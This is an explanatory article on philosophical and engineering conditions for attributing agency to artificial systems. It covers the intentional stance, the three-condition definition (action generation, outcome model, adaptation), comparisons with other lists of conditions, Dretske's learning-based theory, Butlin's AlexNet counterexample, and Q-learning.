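# Conditions for attributing agency to artificial systems: action generation, outcome modelling and adaptation

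## What it means to call a system an agent

An agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers have mostly studied agency in human beings, who do things for reasons. Psychologists and biologists also apply the word to animals, computer scientists have applied it to programs and robots for decades, and AI companies now sell products called agents. People in these fields disagree about what qualifies as an agent. Some favour a functional definition, under which a system is an agent if it generates actions toward an objective, represents what those actions lead to, and changes its behaviour when its actions start to have different effects.

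Calling a system an agent has practical consequences. People who regard a system as an agent will expect it to work around obstacles that would stop a simpler mechanism. This matters a great deal for safety analysis, because blocking one route to a bad outcome does little against a system that can find another. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats agency as one of several elements necessary for assigning responsibility. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) notes that many people consider free will a precondition of responsibility. On his account, free will requires agency, a choice between alternatives and control over the resulting action. Mistakenly attributing agency also carries risks. At a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers that Facal (2026) describes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi warned that people who treat language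 models as agents will end up trusting them where they should not.

### The engineering use, and four examples

Engineers tend to define agents in undemanding terms. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from IBM Research, collects several definitions from the field. Pattie Maes defined an agent in 1993 as a "system that tries to fulfill a set of goals". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their AI textbook, defined it as anything one can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. Recent definitions mostly add that an agent can break a complex task into steps and carry them out with little supervision. In practice, Miehling and colleagues write, the word now means a language model with access to tools (outside software and services). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the attitude behind this usage, which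 treats the agent itself as a tool to which people hand over routine work.

This definition works well for building things, but it is too broad as an account of what agency is, because nearly everything qualifies. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues objected in 2009 that such definitions rely on words like "sensing", "action" and "goal" without defining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry mentions, only to set aside, an even looser sense in which anything that causes a change in something else is an agent, including acid.

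Four examples show the difficulty. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the boiler on or off. A neural network trained to play chess picks strong moves but no longer learns from the games it plays. A language model with tools, given the job of booking a train ticket, searches a timetable, reads the results and fills in a form. A rat in a laboratory cage presses a lever that delivers food. All four pass Russell and Norvig's test. Yet most people would readily call the rat an agent, would call the thermostat one only as a joke, and would hesitate over the chess network and the language model. An account of agency should explain that hesitation or show that it is misplaced.

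### Actions caused by beliefs and desires

The standard account in philosophy is far more demanding. It goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who around 1960 both explained action in terms of intentional action, and intentional action in terms of reasons. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still your action, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". If you had stumbled against the switch instead, you would not have acted in this sense.

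On Davidson's early view, a reason consists of a desire for some end and a belief about how to achieve it. For example, you want to see the room and believe that the switch will light it, and these two states together cause your hand to move. Many later philosophers, including Michael Bratman, add intentions as a further kind of state that guides long-term planning and does not reduce to beliefs and desires. On both views, an event is an intentional action when it is caused in the right way by mental states that make sense of it from the agent's point of view.

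The last four words are important. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip to escape the weight and danger. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His mental state has caused the very movement he intended, but he has not performed an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cases like this the most serious and persistent problem for the theory. They also matter for machines, because they show that the right output may not be an action, even when the right inner state caused it.

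Under the standard theory, the language model that books a ticket is an agent only if it has something like a desire for the ticket and a belief that submitting the form will secure it, and if these states cause what it types. This is hard to check. Most defenders of the theory are realists about the mind, who hold that a system has a belief only if it has the right internal states with the right content, and what gives an internal state its content is one of the most disputed questions in philosophy. Programmers have long built "belief-desire-intention" agents, which have a separate data structure for each of the three, but calling a table of facts "beliefs" does not show that the system has beliefs.

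So opinions on language models divide roughly as opinions on belief do. According to Facal's account of the symposium, Hattiangadi denied that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, arguing that they only reproduce patterns in linguistic data and resemble agents superficially. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by contrast, concludes that on a wide range of accounts of belief and desire, systems like language agents (language models set up to plan and act) can have both. List reports an intermediate position from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a model trained only to predict text well might still develop internal states that function as beliefs, since representing the world accurately helps with prediction. On this view, whether any given model has done so is an empirical question.

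The standard theory also has trouble with the rat, which suggests that the problem is not limited to machines. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have the relevant attitudes, which rules out the rat but, oddly, not the language model. Kim Sterelny has argued that an explanation that cites an animal's desire can sometimes be replaced by an equally good one that cites a drive, a more basic mechanism with no representational content. Pacherie (2026) makes the general point in *Agency* that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds. Defenders of the standard theory can fairly reply that they were only describing one central kind of agency and that more basic kinds may exist alongside it, though someone would still have to say what those kinds are.

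### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett avoided the problem by starting from prediction and leaving the search for inner states until later. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will do what its designers built it to do, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People who play chess against a computer do this constantly, as when they reason that it won't take the knight because it can see that it would lose a rook.

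Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense, and that being a believer involves nothing more. The obvious objection is that everything would then count as a believer. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that the strategy gains us nothing here, because we already knew the lectern would not move, whereas it is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and computers will do.

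Dennett grants a thermostat half a dozen beliefs for the sake of argument, but he points out that the same device, wired up differently, could regulate the water in a tank, so its states are barely about heat. Reinterpreting its states in this way gets steadily harder as the device gains abilities, such as seeing that occupants are shivering, using geographical information and choosing between fuel suppliers. On this view, thermostats and people differ by a very long series of small additions.

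Robert Nozick raised a harder objection, that if Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone, we might not be believers from their point of view. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and tones of voice, all with the same effect on the market, and only someone who recognises them as orders for shares can see what they have in common. The observer chooses whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

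List thinks Dennett's criterion still makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than its definition, much as the success of explanations that invoke gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He answers the objection that an AI system is "really" just an algorithm by pointing out that a human being is also a biophysical system, and that a correct description at one level does not make a higher-level description false. His version seems better for testing machines, because evidence can mislead, and if predictive success is only evidence, testers can ask what it is evidence of. Dennett's criterion does not supply a list of abilities to look for.

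### Agency as what a system can do

People who take the functional approach try to supply that list by defining agency in terms of abilities. They leave out the "phenomenal" side, meaning what a state feels like to whoever is in it. Das (2023), in *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, illustrates the distinction with human problem solving. Someone who gets stuck on a problem and forces a way through has done something that an observer can describe from outside, and has also felt the effort as her own, a quality Das calls "mineness". Miehling and colleagues state that their definition is functional and not phenomenal. Calling a system an agent in their sense leaves open whether it is conscious. Some philosophers, however, hold that an agent must be conscious, or that it must be alive.

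Observing a system's behaviour may not be enough to tell whether it meets a functional definition of agency. Two systems that have behaved identically so far may still differ in their abilities, because an ability includes what a system would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen. The ability to represent the results of one's actions also depends partly on inner workings. Someone applying a functional definition therefore has to check more than Dennett's predictor does, but does not have to wait for an agreed theory of belief and desire.

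### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Definitions of this sort usually list conditions. A condition is necessary for agency if nothing can be an agent without meeting it, and sufficient if whatever meets it is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* entry illustrates this with an elephant called Nellie. If all elephants have trunks, having a trunk is necessary for Nellie to be an elephant, and being an elephant is sufficient for her to have a trunk. The usual goal is a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient.

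One counterexample can refute a claim that a condition is necessary or sufficient, as the online guide Skillful Reasoning explains, but the two claims need different kinds of counterexample. To refute "adaptation is necessary for agency", a critic needs an agent that does not adapt, and might propose the chess network. To refute "sensing and acting are sufficient", the critic needs something that senses and acts but is not an agent, and most people would suggest a thermostat. Both refutations work only if people already agree on whether the example is an agent. Someone who considers a thermostat a very simple agent can reject the second refutation, so much of the dispute over definitions of agency is about which examples count as agents.

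A "condition" for agency can also mean two things: evidence that a system is an agent, or part of what makes it one. If someone opens a locked door without force, that is evidence that they used the key, but it doesn't explain why they used it. Similarly, adaptation could turn out to be an excellent sign of agency without being part of what makes a system an agent.

### Policies, objectives and models

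Much of the technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A program that begins with random chess moves, scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and gradually shifts toward the moves that led to wins is a simple case. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the basic loop. At each step $t$ the agent has an internal state $z_t$, and its policy $\pi$ turns that state into an action:

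$$a_t = \pi(z_t)$$

The environment, which is whatever the agent interacts with, returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, and the agent uses it to update its internal state. For a thermostat, the environment is the room and its boiler, and the policy is a rule such as "heat below 19 degrees, otherwise don't". In this diagram, "agent" is only the label of one box, and it applies to a thermostat as well as to a rat.

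An objective is the standard by which some results count as better than others; for the chess network it is winning. In reinforcement learning the objective takes the form of a number, the reward, that follows each action, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting situation, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the ways things might go under policy $\pi$. If a rat gets one pellet for each lever press and none for anything else, and only pellets count as reward, the best policy is to keep pressing.

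Two things can change in such a system, and they are easy to confuse. The internal state changes with every observation. The policy depends on a set of parameters (in a neural network, the weights), which in Murphy's scheme a separate learning algorithm may update on a slower timescale. A policy whose parameters stay fixed after training is called a frozen policy. The chess network no longer learns from its defeats, but it still responds to each new position. A language model with fixed weights likewise still takes in input from its user and tools during a task, and its behaviour can change considerably as a result.

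The remaining distinction is between model-based and model-free choice. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists a model that mimics how the environment behaves, which other authors call a world model, as an optional part of reinforcement learning. Model-based choice uses such a model to predict what each action will lead to, as when a rat presses a lever because it expects a pellet and wants one. Model-free choice relies on stored values of past actions, as when a rat presses because pressing has been rewarded before, without predicting what it will get. The two rats may press at exactly the same rate as long as nothing in the cage changes.

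## The three-condition definition and other lists of conditions

Miehling and colleagues proposed their definition in February 2025, as groundwork for an argument about systems in which many AI agents interact with each other and with people. They call what it defines functional agency. A system has functional agency if it meets three conditions:

1. Action generation: it can use information from its environment to generate actions that tend toward some objective.
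2. Outcome model: it is "capable of representing relationships between actions and outcomes".
3. Adaptation: it can adapt its behaviour "in response to changes in the outcome model" so as to keep up or improve its performance toward the objective.

Action generation separates a system that pursues something from an object that ends up somewhere by accident, such as a stone that rolls to the bottom of a hill. Outcome modelling is a condition because choosing an action for its result requires some representation of which actions lead to which results. Miehling and colleagues argue that a system without adaptation could not stay goal-directed over time. They took the core idea from a causal definition by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

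Miehling and colleagues evidently mean that each of the three conditions is necessary for agency and that the three together are sufficient. Their definition uses the word "if", which strictly makes the conditions only sufficient. But they also exclude thermostats because a thermostat cannot adapt, and that follows only if adaptation is necessary.

### Levels under each condition

Each condition comes in levels. The lowest level of action generation is a reactive policy, which maps the current observation directly to an action, $a_t = \pi(o_t)$, and has no memory. A stateful policy acts on an internal state, as in Murphy's $a_t = \pi(z_t)$, so its actions can depend on the past. At the epistemic level, a system draws on abstract knowledge that need not have a fixed format, as people do when they reason through an unfamiliar problem.

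The levels of the outcome model follow a hierarchy that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal knowledge. At the level of association, a rat has registered that pellets and lowered levers occur together. At the level of intervention, it represents that pressing the lever will bring a pellet. At the counterfactual level, it could represent that the pellet it just received would not have come if it had left the lever alone.

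Adaptation is contextual when a system adjusts to its circumstances or recent history while the parameters of its policy stay the same. It is parametric when the system updates those parameters, and reflective when the system reasons about how to change, for instance by giving up trial and error in favour of a rule. Miehling and colleagues grade five systems on these scales, here arranged from lowest to highest:

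| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reactive: heats or cools according to the measured temperature | None: the model is implicit in the design | None: the thresholds are fixed |
| Language model | Stateful: responds from the context it has kept during the session | Association: correlations between prompts and responses | Contextual: uses the context to change how it processes information |
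| Autonomous car | Stateful: steers and brakes according to the estimated state of the car and its surroundings | Intervention: how steering and braking affect position and speed | Contextual: adjusts its driving to conditions |
| Robotic gripper | Stateful: sets force and movement by the estimated position of the object | Intervention: how force and motion move the object | Parametric: updates its policy after success or failure |
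| Human | Epistemic: acts on flexible knowledge and beliefs | Counterfactual: imagines and reflects on hypothetical scenarios | Reflective: evaluates and changes how they learn |

The five systems can be ranked in a single order because none of them ranks above another on one condition and below it on a different one. This depends on the choice of examples. A film recommender that retrains every night on what people clicked ranks below the car on outcome modelling, because it works from associations, but above the car on adaptation, because it updates its parameters. The definition has no rule for deciding which of the two has more agency.

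The order of the levels is also open to dispute. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies AI safety with causal models, borrow a different scale of adaptation from Dennett. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are creatures that adapt only by evolving, those that learn from experience, those that plan and those that learn from others. They think language models probably belong at the top, since people can teach them things in the prompt. On the previous scale, this same ability puts language models at the lowest level of adaptation.

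Neither scale measures how well a system copes with change. A language model that detects mid-conversation that its approach is failing may handle far more kinds of change than a gripper that updates its parameters. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring this more directly by how fast a system adapts, how much of its performance it recovers, and which changes in its environment and goal it can handle.

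The grade of "association" for language models may be the most outdated entry. Miehling and colleagues support it mostly with studies from 2023, in which models had trouble telling correlation from causation.

### A threshold that comes in degrees

Miehling and colleagues state conditions that a system either meets or fails, but they also write that functional agency is "not a binary notion". The two claims are compatible if the threshold for agency is the lowest level on each of the three scales. A thermostat has no outcome model and doesn't adapt, so it doesn't qualify. A system that reaches at least the lowest level on all three scales has agency, and its levels show how much.

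This mostly works, but the thermostat is still a problem. Miehling and colleagues write that generating actions toward an outcome depends on having a model of how actions relate to outcomes, yet they credit the thermostat with action generation and deny it a model. Presumably they mean that the engineer knew that boilers warm rooms and built this knowledge into the wiring. If a model in the engineer's head is enough, a system can generate actions without representing their outcomes. If it isn't, the thermostat shouldn't be credited with action generation either, and the outcome model is no longer a separate condition, because everything that generates actions already has one.

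### Changes in the world and changes in the model

The phrase "changes in the outcome model" is ambiguous. An outcome model is a representation, so a change in it should be a change in how the system represents the world. But Miehling and colleagues also explain adaptation as modifying behaviour "when the relationship between actions and outcomes changes", and their example is a gripper that becomes less responsive to commands. This change in the hardware happens whether or not the system represents it.

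The two readings can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a railway company changes its website so that the button for buying a ticket now only saves a draft, but the page looks the same. A language model that someone has asked to book a ticket presses the button and reports success. If adapting means responding to changes in the world, the model has failed, since it carried on as before even though its action no longer leads to a ticket. If adapting means responding to changes in its own picture of the world, it has not failed, because that picture never changed. It might even pass easily, since it would look for another way to pay if it were told about the new button.

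Now suppose that the website is unchanged but the user wrongly tells the model that the button only saves drafts. The model avoids the button and buys nothing. It has responded sensibly to a change in its picture of what the button does, although nothing on the website called for a response and its performance got worse.

A better condition would combine the two readings by requiring that, when the world changes, the system receives enough evidence to find out and then changes its behaviour for the better. Miehling and colleagues come close to this by including the words "if they were aware" in their version of Kenton's definition. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, describes the step between the change in the world and the change in behaviour. It treats the capacity for learning as the capacity to detect that an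 outcome differs from what the system expected and to revise the expectation. In the first ticket case, the absence of a confirmation email could have started this process.

The choice of reading also affects how the conditions relate to each other. If adaptation is a response to a change in an inner model, only a system with a model can adapt, so the second condition is redundant. If it is a response to a change in the world, a system without a model might be able to adapt, and the definition alone doesn't settle whether any can. The reading about the world is also easier to test, because changing what a button does is far easier than editing what a neural network represents about it.

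### Choosing means and choosing ends

A system can meet these conditions without having chosen its objective. Miehling and colleagues limit functional agency to autonomy in means, or "solution autonomy", and distinguish it from autonomy in ends, the ability to generate one's own goals. A language model that books a train ticket may choose which website to use and identify the cheapest train, but the user has decided on the journey.

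The line is harder to draw in long tasks. When one AI agent hands part of a task to another, it sets the other's goal, and Miehling and colleagues accept that the pair then has some goal autonomy that neither agent has alone. They add that the human's original instruction constrains each further subgoal less as the chain gets longer. But the subgoals are still supposed to serve the original task, so setting them falls well short of deciding what to pursue in the first place.

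Chai and Railton report that people still specify most of the goals of AI systems, as when a passenger gives a driverless car its destination. In their view, the concept of agency does not require this, since humans and other animals revise their final goals as well as their plans. According to Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, a mark of high autonomy is that a system can develop goals its designer did not intentionally give it.

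Leaving ends out seems reasonable for a functional definition. An employee who carries out a task her manager chose is still acting, and how she deals with obstacles does not depend on who chose the task. A critic could answer that the employee had her own reasons for taking on the task, such as wanting to be paid, and that the language model has no such reasons.

### Seven other lists

Much of the variation among lists of conditions comes from their different purposes. Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), wanted to show that something can do good or evil without having a mind. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, started from the simplest living cells. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), asked whether companies and committees can be agents. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, in the 2023 report that Das draws on, treated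 agency as a possible indicator of consciousness. The others set out to compare humans, animals and machines.

| List | Conditions or dimensions | What it adds to the three conditions | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Interactivity, autonomy, adaptability | Changing state without a stimulus | The objective and the outcome model |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Individuality, interactional asymmetry, normativity | A boundary and norms that the system itself produces | The outcome model |
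| MacDermott and colleagues | Freedom, influence, adaptation | The range of options and the size of their effects | The outcome model as a separate condition |
| List and Pettit | Representation, motivation, intervention in the environment | Motivation as a state of the system | Adaptation |
| Dung | Goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, intentionality | Acting without human help, long-term plans, reflection on reasons | Adaptation as a separate dimension; learning falls under autonomy |
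| Butlin and colleagues | Learning from feedback and selecting outputs in pursuit of goals | Flexibility between competing goals | The outcome model, which belongs to a separate indicator called embodiment |
| Chai and Railton | Representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, autonomy | Self-monitoring and independence from outside control | Little; adaptation results from learning and decision-making together |

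Only Floridi and Sanders leave goals out of their conditions. They define interactivity as responding to a stimulus by changing state, autonomy as the ability to change state without a stimulus, and adaptability as the ability to change the rules that govern these changes. A program that scrambled its own rules at random would count as adaptable under this definition, whereas Miehling and colleagues count only changes that maintain or improve performance. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, note that goals are missing and add normativity, from Barandiaran's list, as a fourth condition. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues against treating existing AI systems as agents comparable to humans or other organisms, partly on the grounds that the tentacles of an octopus also meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria.

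Floridi and Sanders also make agency relative to a level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer tracks. For example, the rules of a language model with fixed weights never change if the observer counts the conversation so far as part of the model's state, but they seem to change constantly if she tracks only the latest question and the answer, because the same question gets different answers at different points in the conversation.

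Barandiaran and colleagues argue for their conditions with cases that lack one or more of them. A gas in a container is not an individual, because the container sets its boundary. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor follows none of her norms, so it is not an action. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's need for warmth supplies a norm, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three conditions and is an agent.

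The asymmetry condition took them the most work. Defining the agent as whichever side supplies the energy fails for a gliding bird, which lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements. Statistical measures of influence run into the case of two people going off a cliff, one diving and one falling, whose descents look almost the same. Their solution is that an agent sometimes changes the terms of its interaction with the environment:

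$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for $S$ and $E$ are symmetric between the agent and the environment. In the equation for $\Delta p$, the agent changes one of those conditions, $p$, during some interval $T$. The diver does this by jumping, which replaces solid ground with free fall.

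Different things count as agents under this list and the three-condition definition. Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium as an agent whether or not it represents the outcomes of its actions. The autonomous car is an agent under Miehling and colleagues' definition, but it would not meet Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, because people decide what belongs to the car and what counts as driving well.

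Of the three conditions, the outcome model is the one that other lists most often omit, though for different reasons. MacDermott and colleagues leave it out because they hold that adaptation already requires a causal model. Dung requires it only for high goal-directedness, where a system must represent both how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them. For minimal goal-directedness, it is enough that Dennett's intentional stance works on the system. List and Pettit require a system to represent how things are, which is a weaker requirement than representing what its actions do. A device could register that a room is cold without representing that heating would warm it.

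### Thresholds and profiles

Some of these accounts give necessary conditions, so that a system either is an agent or is not, while others describe a system's agency as a profile of scores on several dimensions.

Only a threshold can settle whether a rule about "agents" applies to a given product, or whether a benchmark for agents should include it. A threshold also allows counterexamples to refute a theory. But it does not distinguish among the systems that pass, and a small difference near the line can have large consequences. The line also varies between accounts, as the thermostat shows. MacDermott and colleagues rank it below a fish, which they rank below a human, but never exclude it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) denies it agency in the stronger sense because it only reacts. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*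 (2026) excludes it because it cannot evaluate alternatives, which is yet another reason, separate from its inability to adapt.

Profiles are better for comparison. Dung gives an exact meaning to the claim that system $A$ has more agency than system $B$. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are their scores on dimension $i$, the claim is true when

$$a_i \geq b_i \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad a_j > b_j \text{ for at least one } j$$

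By this rule, many pairs have no ranking. MacDermott and colleagues say that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go, pursues its goal more coherently than humans do but has far fewer options, so on their dimensions neither has more agency overall. The film recommender and the car can't be ranked against each other either. *A Matter of Time* (2026) defends a similar conclusion about thresholds, arranging them in a partial order, in which some pairs have a ranking and others do not. It argues that conditions such as anticipation and viability can occur without each other, especially in engineered systems, so counting components or using one scale will not work. The missing rankings seem to me a minor loss, since they only reflect that the systems are good at different things.

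A profile cannot show where agency begins unless someone sets a minimum requirement. Chai and Railton don't insist on one, and allow that a motion-sensitive light switch may have the most basic kind of agency, though not much of it. Dung requires at least minimal goal-directedness, so a robot that picks its movements at random is not an agent, even though it may start moving by itself and affect its surroundings. The choice of dimensions also needs a separate justification. Dung defends the five by their usefulness, so someone with other uses in mind could reasonably choose others.

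Several accounts therefore combine the two forms, and where they put adaptation makes a large difference. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises a scheme by Bommarito and colleagues in which a goal, perception and action are enough for minimal agency. Adaptation, meaning modifying behaviour in response to user feedback, is one of the further requirements for an "agentic system". The scheme would seem to count the thermostat as a minimal agent.

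Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, sets three minimum requirements: measurable effects on the environment, goal-directed behaviour that involves planning over several steps, and a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. Bent then grades systems that meet these requirements on five dimensions, including learning and adaptation. A standard robot vacuum cleaner meets the requirements, although it cannot improve through experience. Yet Bent rejects older expert systems, which apply fixed rules, partly because they do not learn, which is inconsistent with treating learning as optional for the vacuum cleaner.

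For many practical purposes, the separate scores are more useful than a yes-or-no verdict on agency. Dung points out that when a system has low efficacy, meaning that it relies on humans to affect the world, people can limit its influence by refusing to help once they notice it working against them. They can't do this with a system that acts directly, even if both count as agents. But the conditions still have to be defined before a system can be scored. Placing the chess network on a scale of adaptation requires deciding whether responding to a new position counts as adapting, just as a yes-or-no answer does.

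## Action generation: what makes an output an action toward an objective

Many things have effects that serve some objective, but most of them are not agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock serves the objective of reducing the flow of water, but the fit is accidental, and the rock would not have changed if the pipe had been wider.

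The heart is harder to exclude. Hearts exist because they pump blood, and a heart that pumps badly is defective, whereas a rock that lets water past has not failed at anything. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the heart to argue that an agent's activity must be subject to some standard of success, but that this isn't enough to make something an agent. An image classifier raises a similar problem. Its job is to label photographs, which it can do well or badly, and its output depends on the photograph it is given, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Miehling and colleagues require actions "in the direction of some objective", so they need a way to distinguish the rat pressing its lever from the rock, the heart and the classifier.

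### Dretske's theory

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and he explained "thought" in terms simple enough to apply to a bird. As Butlin sets out the theory, a system's output of type $B$ is an action if it comes about in the following way:

1. Internal states of some type $R$ correlate with a feature $E$ of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type $B$ when it is in an $R$-state.
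3. This learning happens partly because $R$-states correlate with $E$.

Suppose a bird is exploring and pecking at things. When a red pellet comes into view, the bird's visual system enters a particular state, which at first has no special connection with pecking. The bird happens to peck at a red pellet, which tastes good, and after some repetition the visual state comes to cause pecking. Here $E$ is the presence of a red pellet, $R$ is the visual state and $B$ is pecking and eating. The correlation between $R$ and $E$ matters because, if $R$ had occurred at random, pecking in that state would not have reliably brought food and the bird would not have learned to do it. Dretske concludes that $R$ now represents red pellets, and he is even willing to say that the bird believes one is in front of it.

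The requirement about correlation comes from Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which Lockery and Stich (1989) illustrate with a garage door in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*. On a warm day, a friend's garage door suddenly opens. The triggering cause is the heat bending a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. The structuring cause is the reason someone connected the thermostat to the door, which might be to cool the house, to let the dog out, or because they thought it was funny.

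The same two questions arise for a rat that presses a lever when a light comes on. A neuroscientist might trace the whole process from eye to paw without explaining why the light makes the rat press the lever rather than groom itself. The light has this effect because pressing brought food only when the light was on. The rat's internal state therefore causes pressing partly because of what that state indicates about the world.

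Dretske's account also suggests an answer to Davidson's unnerved climber. It requires the internal state to produce the behaviour through the route that learning established, and nothing the climber has learned established the route through his nervousness.

Lockery and Stich think Dretske's theory fits what neuroscientists know about conditioning but is a poor model of human belief. This is a problem for his larger project, but it matters less for action generation, which doesn't require anything like human belief.

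### Why learning, and not evolution or design?

Dennett objected that Dretske had not explained why learning must be what connects a state to a response. Engineers put the metal strip in a thermostat because its curvature tracks the temperature, so that correlation explains the thermostat's behaviour as well as it explains the bird's. Natural selection can make the connection in the same way.

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes how selection can determine what an internal state is for. Dennett's example is a vending machine that accepts American quarters but can't tell them apart from a coin issued in Panama. If a Panamanian drinks company selects the machine to detect the Panamanian coins, accepting one becomes correct and accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, although the machine has learned nothing and works as before. Dennett applies the same reasoning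 to human minds, which he regards as products of natural selection.

One defence of the learning requirement is that, without it, thermostats and plants would perform actions. Dretske discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so some internal state must track the season. Butlin calls this defence simple but unsatisfying. It won't persuade anyone who accepts that a thermostat is a very simple agent.

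A better reply appeals to autonomy, in Russell and Norvig's sense of some independence from what a system's designers knew. The engineer knew how the metal strip behaves and built that knowledge into the thermostat, whereas the bird learned about the pellets itself. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, makes a similar argument about control. He describes a program that plays a defender in a simple game. Before each move, an attacker shows an arrow, and the defender has to step in the right direction to block the attacker. The program starts with no link between arrows and directions and builds one from its record of successful blocks. Räz argues that the designers thereby give up control over what the program does, and the program acquires it.

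This shows why learning is important, but strictly requiring it has awkward results. A newly hatched turtle has had no chance to learn to crawl to the sea, yet it would be odd to deny that the crawl is something the turtle does. Räz accepts the equivalent result for people, that they are not agents at birth. Dretske went further and claimed that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's own book discusses artificial networks that learn.

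Miehling and colleagues don't require learning for action generation, which is why they can credit the thermostat with it.

### The case of AlexNet

Butlin accepts Dretske's learning requirement but argues that the theory is still too weak. His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, the network assigns each image a probability for every category, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the correct label more likely in future. Eventually some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training preserved this connection because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, so if the bird's pecking counts as an action, AlexNet's labelling of a panda does too.

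Butlin thinks this refutes the theory, since AlexNet pursues no goal. A defender of Dretske could accept that labelling a panda is a very basic action. But Butlin supports his intuition by identifying a difference between AlexNet and systems that do seem to pursue goals.

AlexNet is a product of supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct answer to each input and the system's outputs have no effect on later inputs. Labelling a picture "panda", for example, doesn't change which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, which doesn't show which action would have been best, and each action affects the situation the system faces next. To do well, the system has to reach situations where more reward is available.

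Butlin therefore also requires that, when a system learns to produce certain outputs in response to certain inputs, the learning process is sensitive to the outputs' "instrumental value". This means that the process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and that it serves to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. On this account, an action is an output that a system produces because of what it makes possible later.

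### How Q-learning takes later effects into account

Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, shows how a fairly simple program can meet this requirement. The program keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

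$R$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action available there. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far the estimate moves with each update.

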